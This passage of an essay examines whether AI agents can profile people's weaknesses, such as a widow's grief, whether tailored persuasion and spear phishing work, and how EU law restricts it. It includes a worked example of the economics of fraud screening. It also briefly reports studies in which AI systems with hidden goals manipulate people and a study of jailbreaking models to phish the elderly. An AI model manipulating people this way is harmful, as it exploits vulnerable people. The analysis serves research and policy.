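Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, ran the most direct test of whether models can tell how someone feels. Eighty American adolescents, from a study that deliberately recruited many at risk of suicide, donated their private Instagram messages and answered eight questionnaires. Ten open models tried to predict their answers from the past month's messages.

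With the best method, the correlation between the models' ratings and the teenagers' own reports was 0.38 for how often they had discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. All of these leave visible traces in messages. The correlation was only 0.05 for sense of belonging and −0.22 for how supported the teenagers felt, so those whom the models rated as well supported tended to report slightly less support. With so few people, the negative correlation could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that friends send comforting messages to people who are struggling.

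The models' written reasoning shows how they went wrong. One model based a high support score on friends' offers of help, although the teenager had reported no support. Another based the top belonging score on affectionate messages, although the person had reported very little sense of belonging. A third predicted no trouble with internet use because it found none mentioned, although the teenager had reported a good deal.

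The best commercial models are larger than these and would probably find more of the relevant messages. Ding and colleagues argue that using them wouldn't solve the problem, since a model can't recover a feeling that the messages don't express. This seems right for an agent reading about Joan on staff pages and a choir's site, which contain far less than a month of private messages. It is much less reassuring about the bereavement forum, because if Joan writes there that the evenings are unbearable, the agent can simply copy it.

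Other recent studies assess posts more than people. Kim (2026), in *Why Are We Lonely?*, used GPT models to compare loneliness in Reddit posts by people caring for a relative and by others. The models' accuracy was 76% for the carers and 80% for the others. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an open model with no special training came close to a purpose-built one at recognising depressive emotions in posts, scoring 0.75 against 0.80 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the emotion in a single post doesn't establish whether its writer is depressed.

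Models may also overestimate distress. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that estimates of users' distress taken from a model's internal activity were higher than human ratings. This fits the inflated neuroticism scores in Peters and Matz's study, though Marengo and colleagues found no such inflation.

The evidence on money is mostly about income. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Income doesn't reveal who is in debt, since people with good salaries can owe a great deal, and it certainly doesn't reveal who would panic at a letter from a lender. On gambling, Priva-See's published examples came from screenshots of betting apps, which show that someone has placed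 a bet but not that they have a gambling problem. There is considerably less evidence that models can detect weaknesses than that they can detect demographics, and the measured accuracy is lower.

### Why most of the people flagged don't have the weakness

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something uncommon. Suppose that 5% of adults in Joan's town are severely lonely. A model flags 80% of the lonely people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 85% of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 adults, 50 are lonely, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 15% of the remaining 950, which is about 143 people. The chance that a flagged person is lonely is therefore

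(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.1825 ≈ 22%.

Nearly four out of five people with "severely lonely" in their file are nothing of the kind.

These rates are optimistic. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a model this good would pick out the lonely person from a pair, one lonely and one not, about 91% of the time, which is better than Kosinski and colleagues achieved for sexual orientation. A model that did so 70% of the time, in the range they found for substance use, would identify only about 38% of lonely people at the same false-alarm rate, and only 12% of the people it flagged would be lonely.

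The model's accuracy depends heavily on how common severe loneliness is in the group. If 30% of recently widowed people are severely lonely (also an invented figure), the original model would be right about 70% of those it flags. An agent that has read the obituary therefore has a better chance of being right about Joan than one that hasn't. But much of its confidence comes from what is true of widows in general, and Joan may not be lonely if, for example, she spends every evening with her sister.

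A fraudster does much better contacting a group in which 22% of people are severely lonely than one in which 5% are. Suppose he has a list of 10,000 people, each conversation costs him $20, and his approach works on one in ten severely lonely people and on nobody else, earning him $2,000 per victim. If he contacts everyone, he spends $200,000 and takes $100,000 from 50 victims. If he contacts only the 1,825 people the model flags, he spends $36,500 and takes $80,000 from 40 victims. Screening the list at AutoProfiler's 59 cents a person adds $5,900, so he makes $37,600 instead of losing $100,000.

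The person running the scheme misses 100 of the 500 lonely people on his list and wastes time on 1,425 people who aren't lonely, but neither error matters much to him. The scheme depends on cheap screening, since investigating everyone on the list at $16 each would wipe out the profit. It also depends on his approach working better on lonely people than on others, which is a separate question from whether a model can find them.

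### False labels in confident reports

The same error rate does Joan much more harm when somebody uses the file to make a decision about her. The recruiter has only one job to fill, so if he reads that she is "emotionally fragile following bereavement", he may call the next candidate instead. The investigator at the law firm may decide that she would make an unreliable witness. Neither has any reason to check whether the label is true.

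A label like "fragile" is also harder to correct than the factual errors that Paleka and colleagues found in their dossiers. Joan can produce a payslip if a file gives the wrong employer, but she has no document to prove that she isn't fragile, and getting angry about the label may seem to confirm it.

Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that a prediction could threaten someone's wellbeing, freedom or even life "even if incorrect". Their example was a shop that predicts pregnancy from purchases and sends vouchers for maternity clothes. The vouchers could endanger an unmarried woman whose family considers pregnancy outside marriage unacceptable, and her family might act before checking whether she is pregnant.

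People seem to dislike false inferences more than true ones. Priva-See's users were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about what others might do with false information, though a few were pleased when the app overestimated their income or status. When an accurate inference bothered them, it was usually because the subject was sensitive.

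Ding and colleagues propose that systems separate what they observed from what they inferred and what they could not establish, and decline to answer when they have too little evidence. The researchers have not tested this, but it would probably help in the recruiter's case. "Her husband died eight months ago; nothing shows how she is coping" is accurate and gives him less reason to drop her than "emotionally fragile" does.

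Describing a woman as "possibly lonely" instead of "lonely" would do little to stop a caller who pretends to have worked with her husband, because he can find out whether she is lonely by talking to her. More accurate models wouldn't stop him either. They would falsely label fewer people as lonely, but they would also give him a better list of people who are.

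## Whether targeting a person's weaknesses works

The marketer selling retirement plans can send Joan the email that does best with people her age, or he can pay for a file on her and send an email that exploits her fear of growing old alone. The file is worth buying only if the second email does better than the first. The two have to be compared, because a good ordinary email works too, and language models write very good ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive.

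A profile can also help someone choose whom to contact, even if everyone gets the same message. The fraudster who screened his list for loneliness could have told everyone he contacted the same story. Most experiments test the message, so they don't measure how much this kind of screening helps.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence comes from three real advertising campaigns, mostly on Facebook, that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran for *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Advertisers on Facebook could select people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used a database of users' Likes and personality scores to pick Likes that were typical of extraverts or introverts, and advertised to people associated with those Likes.

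The first campaign was for a British beauty retailer and reached about 3.1 million women, who made 390 purchases. Half the ads were written to appeal to extraverts and half to introverts, and each audience received both kinds. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those whose ad didn't. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10. Matching did not affect how many women clicked.

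The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched ads to people's openness to experience, their preference for novelty over convention. It reached 84,176 people, and those who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. Nearly all of the gain came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after a matching ad and 0.41% after a mismatched one. People high in openness responded about equally to both.

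Both campaigns compared ads matched to people's personalities with mismatched ones. A mismatched ad may put people off, so this comparison can exaggerate how much better a matched ad works than a neutral one. The third campaign is more informative because it compared a matched ad with the company's normal one. The product was a puzzle game whose usual audience tended to be introverted. The normal ad promised intense action, and the new one offered a way to wind down after a hard day. Of the people who saw the new ad, 0.37% installed the game, compared with 0.32% for the normal one.

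Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not assigned people to the ads at random. Facebook decides which members of an audience see an ad and favours those it expects to respond. The women who saw a matching ad may therefore already have been more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

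The published numbers show uneven delivery but don't settle the dispute. In the crossword campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people low in openness, while the mismatched ad reached 8,926. The difference could come from unequal budgets or from an algorithm that had learned who was likely to respond. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that the platforms' own tools for comparing two ads still don't separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the algorithm's choice of viewers.

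An advertiser has little reason to care whether the psychological match or the algorithm produced the sales. The difference matters a good deal for judging the profile, because if the algorithm found the buyers, the match had a smaller effect than the figure of 1.54 suggests.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) showed political ads directly to survey participants, so no algorithm chose who saw them. They ran four studies in Britain, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten ads on a five-point scale and answered questions that measured their openness. Participants found an ad slightly more persuasive when its style suited their own level of openness. The effect was less than half as large for ads written by ChatGPT as for real Facebook ads, and for ads written by the older GPT-3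 it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers simulated 100,000 viewers to show what such a small effect could do at scale. Replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved 2,490 of them past the midpoint of the scale. Those viewers rated an ad as persuasive, but that doesn't mean it would change their vote. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions.

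Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to protect them, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which used the same kind of ads. Targeting may also affect spending. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants who saw an AI-written iPhone ad aimed at extraverts were willing to pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The paper doesn't report any actual purchases.

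### Messages fitted to demographic facts

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 would write more persuasive messages if given details about the reader. Each participant received a message of about 200 words, written by the model, on one of four political issues. Some received a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, some received one tailored to false details, and others received the best general message the model could write.

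The general message moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points on average, the message accurately tailored to the person by 4.83, and the falsely tailored one by 3.12. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. On sanctions against China, though, the general message did clearly better, moving opinion by 11.94 points compared with 7.29 for the accurately tailored one. Messages that used nine details about a person did no better than messages that used one.

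The false details are a useful check on the earlier advertising studies. On support for NATO, accurate targeting moved opinion by 5.62 points and false targeting by only 0.96, but the general message moved it by 8.37. When an experiment finds that matched messages persuade more than mismatched ones, much of the difference may arise because a poor match weakens a message.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe, or may write to a stereotype of them. Joan, for example, might well delete an email that assumes a widow of fifty-four must be frightened of the future.

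Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't personalise effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected other experiments to find a benefit. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues.

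Demographic targeting has worked in at least one large experiment. Tappin and colleagues found that it had a significant advantage over other strategies, although Hackenburg and Margetts note that this depended on the issue. In the first phase, according to MIT Sloan, more than 23,000 people were assigned either to a control group or to watch one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to learn which ads worked with which people. GPT-4 had no such results to draw on, and neither does a research agent that recommends how to approach Joan, since it has never tried an approach on anyone like her.

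### Conversations, and a corrected result

Personal data might be more useful in conversation, because a persuader can use it at the right moment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

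When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without the data. That comparison changes two things at once, the debater and the data. GPT-4 without the data already had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, although that difference could be chance. What the data added is the ratio between the two:

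1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

So GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. With 150 debates in each of the four combinations, the experiment was too small to tell whether the data had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

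*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still repeats the uncorrected reading, citing the 81.2% and calling personalisation "a decisive factor". Human debaters did slightly worse when they had the data, though that difference could also be due to chance.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger and more precise experiment, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried several kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the participant's own explanation of it. In others, they also used age, gender, party and similar details to train the model or to choose among its possible replies.

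Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The effect is real but small compared with others in the study. Using a conversation instead of a fixed message added 2.9 points with one model and 3.6 with another. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points over just asking it to be persuasive. Some approaches drawn from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just asking the model to be persuasive.

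Part of the reason may be that people reveal personal information during the conversation itself. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a person who explains her views for that long reveals much of what a file would contain. Joan would also reveal things to a caller who pretends to have known her husband, so a file may help him most at the start, when he has to decide whether to ring her and needs a reason for her to stay on the line.

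### Why the results differ

Demographic facts are a poor guide to what persuades someone. You can't tell from Joan's age and job whether she buys things out of fear or habit. Messages fitted to people's motives seem to work somewhat better. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests of such messages, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion, so matching accounts for about 3% of the variation in how people respond (0.17² ≈ 0.03). A weakness such as grief is closer to a motive than to a demographic fact, so 0.17 is probably the better starting guess for a susceptibility profile. It is still a guess, because exploiting a weakness is different from appealing to something a person wants.

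Whether targeting seems to work also depends on which outcome is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language or personality while it asked for charitable donations. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations didn't change consistently. Similarly, the marketer profits from Joan's trust only if she also buys something.

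*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured donations in two experiments. Wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worse than the others. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, perhaps because the creators of its messages were better matched to their readers. The political studies found the same pattern. Errors in inferred profiles therefore work against the people who use them. If most of the people a model labels lonely are not lonely, a marketer who emails all of them about loneliness may sell less than with an ordinary email.

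Most experiments test a single message or conversation, and tailoring may need longer to work. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested AI-written messages that encouraged 90 people to exercise. Tailoring the messages to personality traits did not detectably improve any individual message, but participants who happened to receive more of the tailored messages found them more appropriate and reported fewer negative feelings. The sample is small and the results are again self-reported ratings, but an effect that builds over many messages could matter in romance fraud, where a fraudster may write to a victim every day for months.

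There are also fewer relevant experiments than the number of papers on AI persuasion suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

### Fraudulent emails

Spear phishing is sending a fraudulent email written for one particular person. It is the closest thing in the experimental literature to what a criminal would do with a research agent's report on Joan.

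In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% when a human helped the AI.

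The gap of 42 percentage points is far larger than any in the political studies, but it doesn't measure the effect of the profile alone. The generic email was ordinary phishing, not the same system's best attempt without information about the recipient, so better writing could account for some of the difference. Each group also had only about 25 people.

Kim, Song and colleagues made the missing comparison in *When LLMs Go Online*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper. They had two models write emails to the same 60 people, with and without searching the web for information about them. The researchers showed participants the emails in a survey and asked what they would do, rather than actually sending the emails.

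With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26.7% of participants said they would click when the model had searched the web, compared with 21.7% when it hadn't. With GPT-4o, the figures were 20% and 10%. In a group of 60, those differences are three people and six people. The percentage was higher with search for both models, so researching the recipient probably helps, but the study can't establish by how much.

When the researchers changed the email's supposed sender, 46.67% of people said they would click, a figure the abstract wrongly reports as an increase in clicks. The version they compared it with, at 26.7%, had also used web research, so the difference came from a more convincing sender and not from knowing more about the recipient.

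The benefit of research also depends on how much the model can find about a person. Just over half of the participants were academics, whose work is widely described online. Among the others, up to 40.7% said that an email contained no information that fitted them, even when the model had searched. In this group of only 27 people, searching made no difference to the click rate for Claude's emails but multiplied the rate for GPT's by about two and a half. Joan, with her staff page and her choir, is more like this group than like the academics.

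A small gain is enough for a fraudster if the research is cheap. Suppose that research persuades 5% more people to click and that one in twenty of those who click loses $2,000 (the second figure is invented). The research then earns him $5 for each person he writes to:

0.05 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $5

That would not pay for a $16 investigation, but Kim and colleagues' system researched and wrote each email for less than four cents. Even the beauty campaign's five extra purchases per 100,000 people would cover that cost, since at $2,000 each they would bring in about ten cents per person.

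As far as the published results show, none of these emails exploited a psychological weakness. Kim and colleagues' emails seemed genuine to recipients because they contained details about the recipients' professional expertise. An email that mentions the right payroll software can fool Joan because it looks like real work, and it would fool a happily married payroll manager just as easily. The phishing studies are good evidence that an ordinary dossier is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that adding a note about Joan's grief would make it more dangerous.

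Heiding and Lermen later studied older people, a group often thought to be vulnerable. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), about 11% of 108 volunteers fell for AI-written phishing emails. The study didn't test whether using a profile of each person's weaknesses would have deceived more of them.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare a good generic pitch with one built on a person's actual weakness, and count how many people in each group acted against their own interests. Almost nobody can run this experiment ethically, and a safer version on the general public would probably miss the effect for statistical reasons.

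Suppose that 5% of people are severely lonely. A generic pitch deceives 1% of everybody, while a pitch that exploits loneliness deceives 10% of the severely lonely and 1% of everyone else. The targeted pitch is ten times as likely to deceive a severely lonely person, but it raises the overall rate from 1% to only 1.45%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 9,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

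Researchers who recruited only severely lonely people would need about 100 in each group. But they would be trying to cheat 100 of those people by exploiting their loneliness, and no ethics committee should allow that. The small average effects in the political experiments are therefore equally compatible with a large effect on a few people and with no special effect on anyone.

The studies that come closest to testing whether targeting a person's weaknesses works give an AI system a hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues found such systems could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes nine experiments with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health, comparing people who talked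 to a model with people who read fixed information cards. Both designs can show that an AI system manipulates people, but they don't isolate the effect of giving it a file on those people beforehand.

An experiment designed to help people could supply some of the missing evidence. Matz and colleagues point out that tailored health messages can change the behaviour of patients and people at risk, and suggest directing highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression to professional advice. Researchers could randomly assign such people to receive either a message about their particular worry or a good general one, then compare how many in each group make an appointment. If the tailored message did no better, that would be some reason to doubt that knowing a person's worry helps a fraudster. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people may resist encouragement to see a doctor but welcome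 encouragement to talk to a friendly stranger.

### What companies' behaviour can show

In 2017, journalists reported on a Facebook document about teenagers who felt "worthless" or "insecure". According to Simchon and colleagues, the company had technology that could identify when teenagers felt this way, but ostensibly used it only in experiments and never offered it to advertisers. However, the headline they cite from the technology site Ars Technica said that Facebook had helped advertisers target these teenagers.

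On either account, the document is evidence that somebody at a very large advertising company thought teenagers' low moments were worth measuring. It isn't evidence that the measurements were right. In Ding and colleagues' study, models given teenagers' private messages could barely detect whether the teenagers felt they belonged. The document also doesn't show that an insecure teenager is more likely to buy something. Facebook was unusually well placed to find out, since it could compare the same person's response to advertisements on good days and bad ones.

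Commercial interest in targeting is weak evidence that it works, because people who sell it have a reason to exaggerate its effects. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, publicly claimed success at exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities, but Simchon and colleagues think it most likely exaggerated.

Gambling is a more troubling case because the weakness and the harm are both well established. Matz and colleagues give the example of someone misusing their method to aim casino advertisements at people prone to pathological gambling. A betting company can target such people without inferring anything from Facebook Likes. Its own records show who chases losses and who bets at four in the morning, and it can send those customers a free bet.

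If those customers then lose more than others, the free bets aren't necessarily the cause, since people who chase losses would lose heavily anyway. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson's objection applies here too, because the people the company chose to contact were different from the start. A gambling company could test whether its offers increase losses by stopping them for a randomly chosen half of its at-risk customers and comparing what the two halves lose. This experiment would expose nobody to an offer they weren't already going to receive, unlike one that sets out to exploit lonely people.

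## What data protection and consumer law forbid

If Joan lives in Ireland, a file on her can break EU law even if it would never help anyone manipulate her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and guesses, and it applies as soon as an agent starts collecting it. The GDPR has no general exception for public pages. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million over a database of faces that the company had built from photographs anyone could find online.

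### Profiling and the reasons that can justify it

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. An agent that copies Joan's job title from the staff page is processing her data, but it only starts profiling her when it infers that she would respond well to a patient caller.

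Profiling is legal if the organisation responsible for it (the controller) has a legal basis and follows the law's general principles. One principle, purpose limitation, requires a controller to collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. If the law firm compiles a file on Joan for the false-invoice case, it can't pass the file to a client who sells pensions. The principle does less to stop the marketer from building his own file, because he is a new controller with his own purpose.

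He still needs a legal basis. Nobody has asked for Joan's consent, so all three people asking about her would probably rely on "legitimate interests". For that basis to apply, the controller must have a lawful and genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and Joan's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

All three probably pass the first part, since even direct marketing can be a legitimate interest under the GDPR's preamble. Necessity is harder to show. The investigator needs to know whether Joan handled the invoices and how to reach her. He might argue that he also needs to know about her loneliness, because nothing else would get her talking as reliably. But this would weaken his case on the third part, because a profile that works better on Joan also puts her at greater risk.

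The third part also depends on what Joan could reasonably expect, which is close to Nissenbaum's question about the norms of a setting. Joan might expect a recruiter to read her professional profile, but she wouldn't expect a stranger to study her husband's obituary for ways to win her over.

The marketer has the weakest case. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Meta could have a legitimate interest in personalised advertising, but held that users' rights outweighed it when Meta tracked them extensively across other websites and apps. Meta therefore needed their consent. The marketer's file is much smaller than Meta's, but the people in it haven't signed up for the marketer's service, as Meta's users had for Meta's.

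### Sensitive facts and inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using special category data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Health includes mental health, but grief and loneliness aren't categories of their own. A note that someone "has barely slept since the funeral" is therefore special category data, while a note that someone "misses being needed" probably isn't.

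The CJEU widened the scope of special category data in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law, which Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) describes as an anti-corruption measure, required officials to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that this was enough to make the information special category data. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

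An agent therefore can't avoid Article 9 by writing "low since the funeral" instead of "depressed" if readers would take them to mean the same thing. Being unsure whether the person is depressed doesn't exempt the agent either. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even though customers might be buying for somebody else. In the Meta case, it said that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, so even a false label of depression is covered.

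Read literally, the 2022 ruling covers many ordinary web pages. The obituary notice that names Joan as a man's widow suggests her sexual orientation, and her choir's website may reveal her religion if the choir sings in church. No regulator could pursue every such page, so the ruling probably matters most when somebody deliberately tries to infer these traits.

One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court reads it narrowly, asking whether the person clearly chose to show the information to the general public. Joan's posts on the bereavement forum are a doubtful case even if anyone can read them, because she published them under a pseudonym. Even if the exception applies, it lifts only the Article 9 ban, and the controller still has to pass the legitimate interests test.

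Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested the exception in case C-446/21. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Meta processed other data about it for advertising. The Court ruled in 2024 that his remark might have made that fact public, but that this did not entitle Meta to collect and analyse other data about his orientation from outside its platform. It also held that a social network may not use everything it gathers for advertising without limits on time or type of data. If Joan told the local paper that she had been depressed after the funeral, the marketer couldn't treat the interview as permission to look for further signs of depression.

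### Telling Joan about the file

Article 14 requires a controller who gets data from somewhere other than the subject to tell her who holds the data, why, what kinds of data they are and where they came from. The controller must do this within a month, or at first contact if that comes sooner. The marketer's first email would have to tell Joan that he has a file on her personal circumstances, partly drawn from her husband's obituary, which would put most people off buying a retirement plan.

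Notices also prompt people to object. In 2019 the Polish regulator fined Bisnode, which had copied data on millions of business owners from public registers and notified only those whose email addresses it had. Of the about 90,000 people who received a notice, more than 12,000 (roughly 13%) objected. A court later set the fine aside but upheld the duty to notify people who were still in business.

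Joan can stop the marketer by objecting, because Article 21 gives her an absolute right to refuse direct marketing and any profiling connected with it. She has only a qualified right to object to the investigator's or recruiter's profiling, which they can override by showing compelling grounds. The investigator may not have to tell her about the file yet, because Article 14 allows exceptions where telling her would seriously impair the purpose or break professional secrecy. Those exceptions make sense for evidence about invoices, but they also make her unlikely to find out if he has added a note on her loneliness.

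The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. This exemption covers address books and photo albums, and it might also cover a neighbour who asks an agent for a file on Joan out of curiosity. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption strictly. In 2003 it refused the exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written on a public web page that a colleague had injured her foot, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. An agent that searches the whole web for information about Joan collects it from outside the home, much as the camera did. But the Court hasn't decided such a case, and a neighbour who keeps the file to himself could reasonably argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to him. Even if he's right, it would be wrong of him to work out how to manipulate her.

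### Selling to someone in grief

The rule that best fits Joan's case is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids aggressive selling. Courts must consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". A husband's death is an obvious example. The rule doesn't require Joan to belong to a vulnerable group, and the seller's own file would help prove that he knew about the death.

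But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it doesn't apply to the recruiter or the investigator. It also covers only how the seller behaves towards Joan, not the file itself. A practice is aggressive only if it significantly impairs her freedom of choice, and a single tactful email about growing old alone might not. The email could still be unlawful, because EU rules on electronic marketing generally require consent before a company sends advertising to a private person who isn't already its customer.

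If the marketer buys an advertisement on a social network instead, the Digital Services Act applies. It bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, and from using any profiling to advertise to children. A platform therefore couldn't target Joan because she seems depressed, but it could perhaps target her because she seems lonely, subject to the GDPR.

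Political advertisers face much stricter rules, which have applied since October 2025. They may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it directly from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not use special category data for profiling, even with consent. A candidate couldn't use an agent's file to target Joan even if it said only that she sings in a choir. It is a little odd that the law protects her more firmly from political advertising than from being sold a bad pension, especially as the measured effects of political targeting are small.

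### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) is about the technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

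1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

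The Commission's examples include a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative for a scam. An AI caller that posed as a former colleague of Joan's husband and then took her savings would very probably meet all four conditions.

The research agent's position is less clear, because it only writes the file. If a person then phones Joan and lies to her, the AI system hasn't obviously deployed a deceptive technique. It is closer to doing so if it also writes the script, since the Commission considers a system manipulative if it tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data and significant harm results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that nobody has to intend the manipulation.

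The harm condition, which has no equivalent in consumer law, excludes most ordinary selling. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it, and how vulnerable they are. A retirement plan that costs Joan slightly more than a rival's wouldn't meet the condition, but one that locked away most of her savings at a loss might.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if they materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require that the system impair informed choice, since the Act treats these people as already less able to protect themselves. But the vulnerability must come from one of the three listed sources.

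Joan's vulnerability probably doesn't qualify. At fifty-four, she is unlikely to count as an older person with reduced capacity. Her grief isn't a disability unless it becomes a long-term impairment. The Commission counts extreme poverty as a social or economic situation and accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count, but it excludes "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person". It doesn't mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it.

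An agent that exploits a man's debts may therefore break Article 5(1)(b), while one that exploits Joan's loneliness in the same way can be banned only under Article 5(1)(a), which requires proof that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and impaired her decision. The Commission accepts that exploiting loneliness may fall under that ban. It also allows authorities to judge highly personalised manipulation by its effect on the particular person rather than an average one, which would help Joan.

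Galli and Novelli want to close the gap by reading "specific social situation" more broadly. They argue that every interaction between a person and an AI system involves vulnerability, to a degree that depends on the system's design. This reading would help people who confide in chatbots, but it would do less for Joan, who never interacts with the agent that profiles her.

The Commission's reading could also prove wrong. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and says authoritative interpretation is reserved for the Court of Justice. National authorities have only begun to enforce the bans. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry.

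### Rules on hiring

The AI Act classes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Some systems that do only a narrow preparatory task are exempt, but a recruitment system that profiles people is always high-risk. The high-risk rules will require risk management, human oversight and records of how the system works, and employers will have to tell candidates that they are using such a system.

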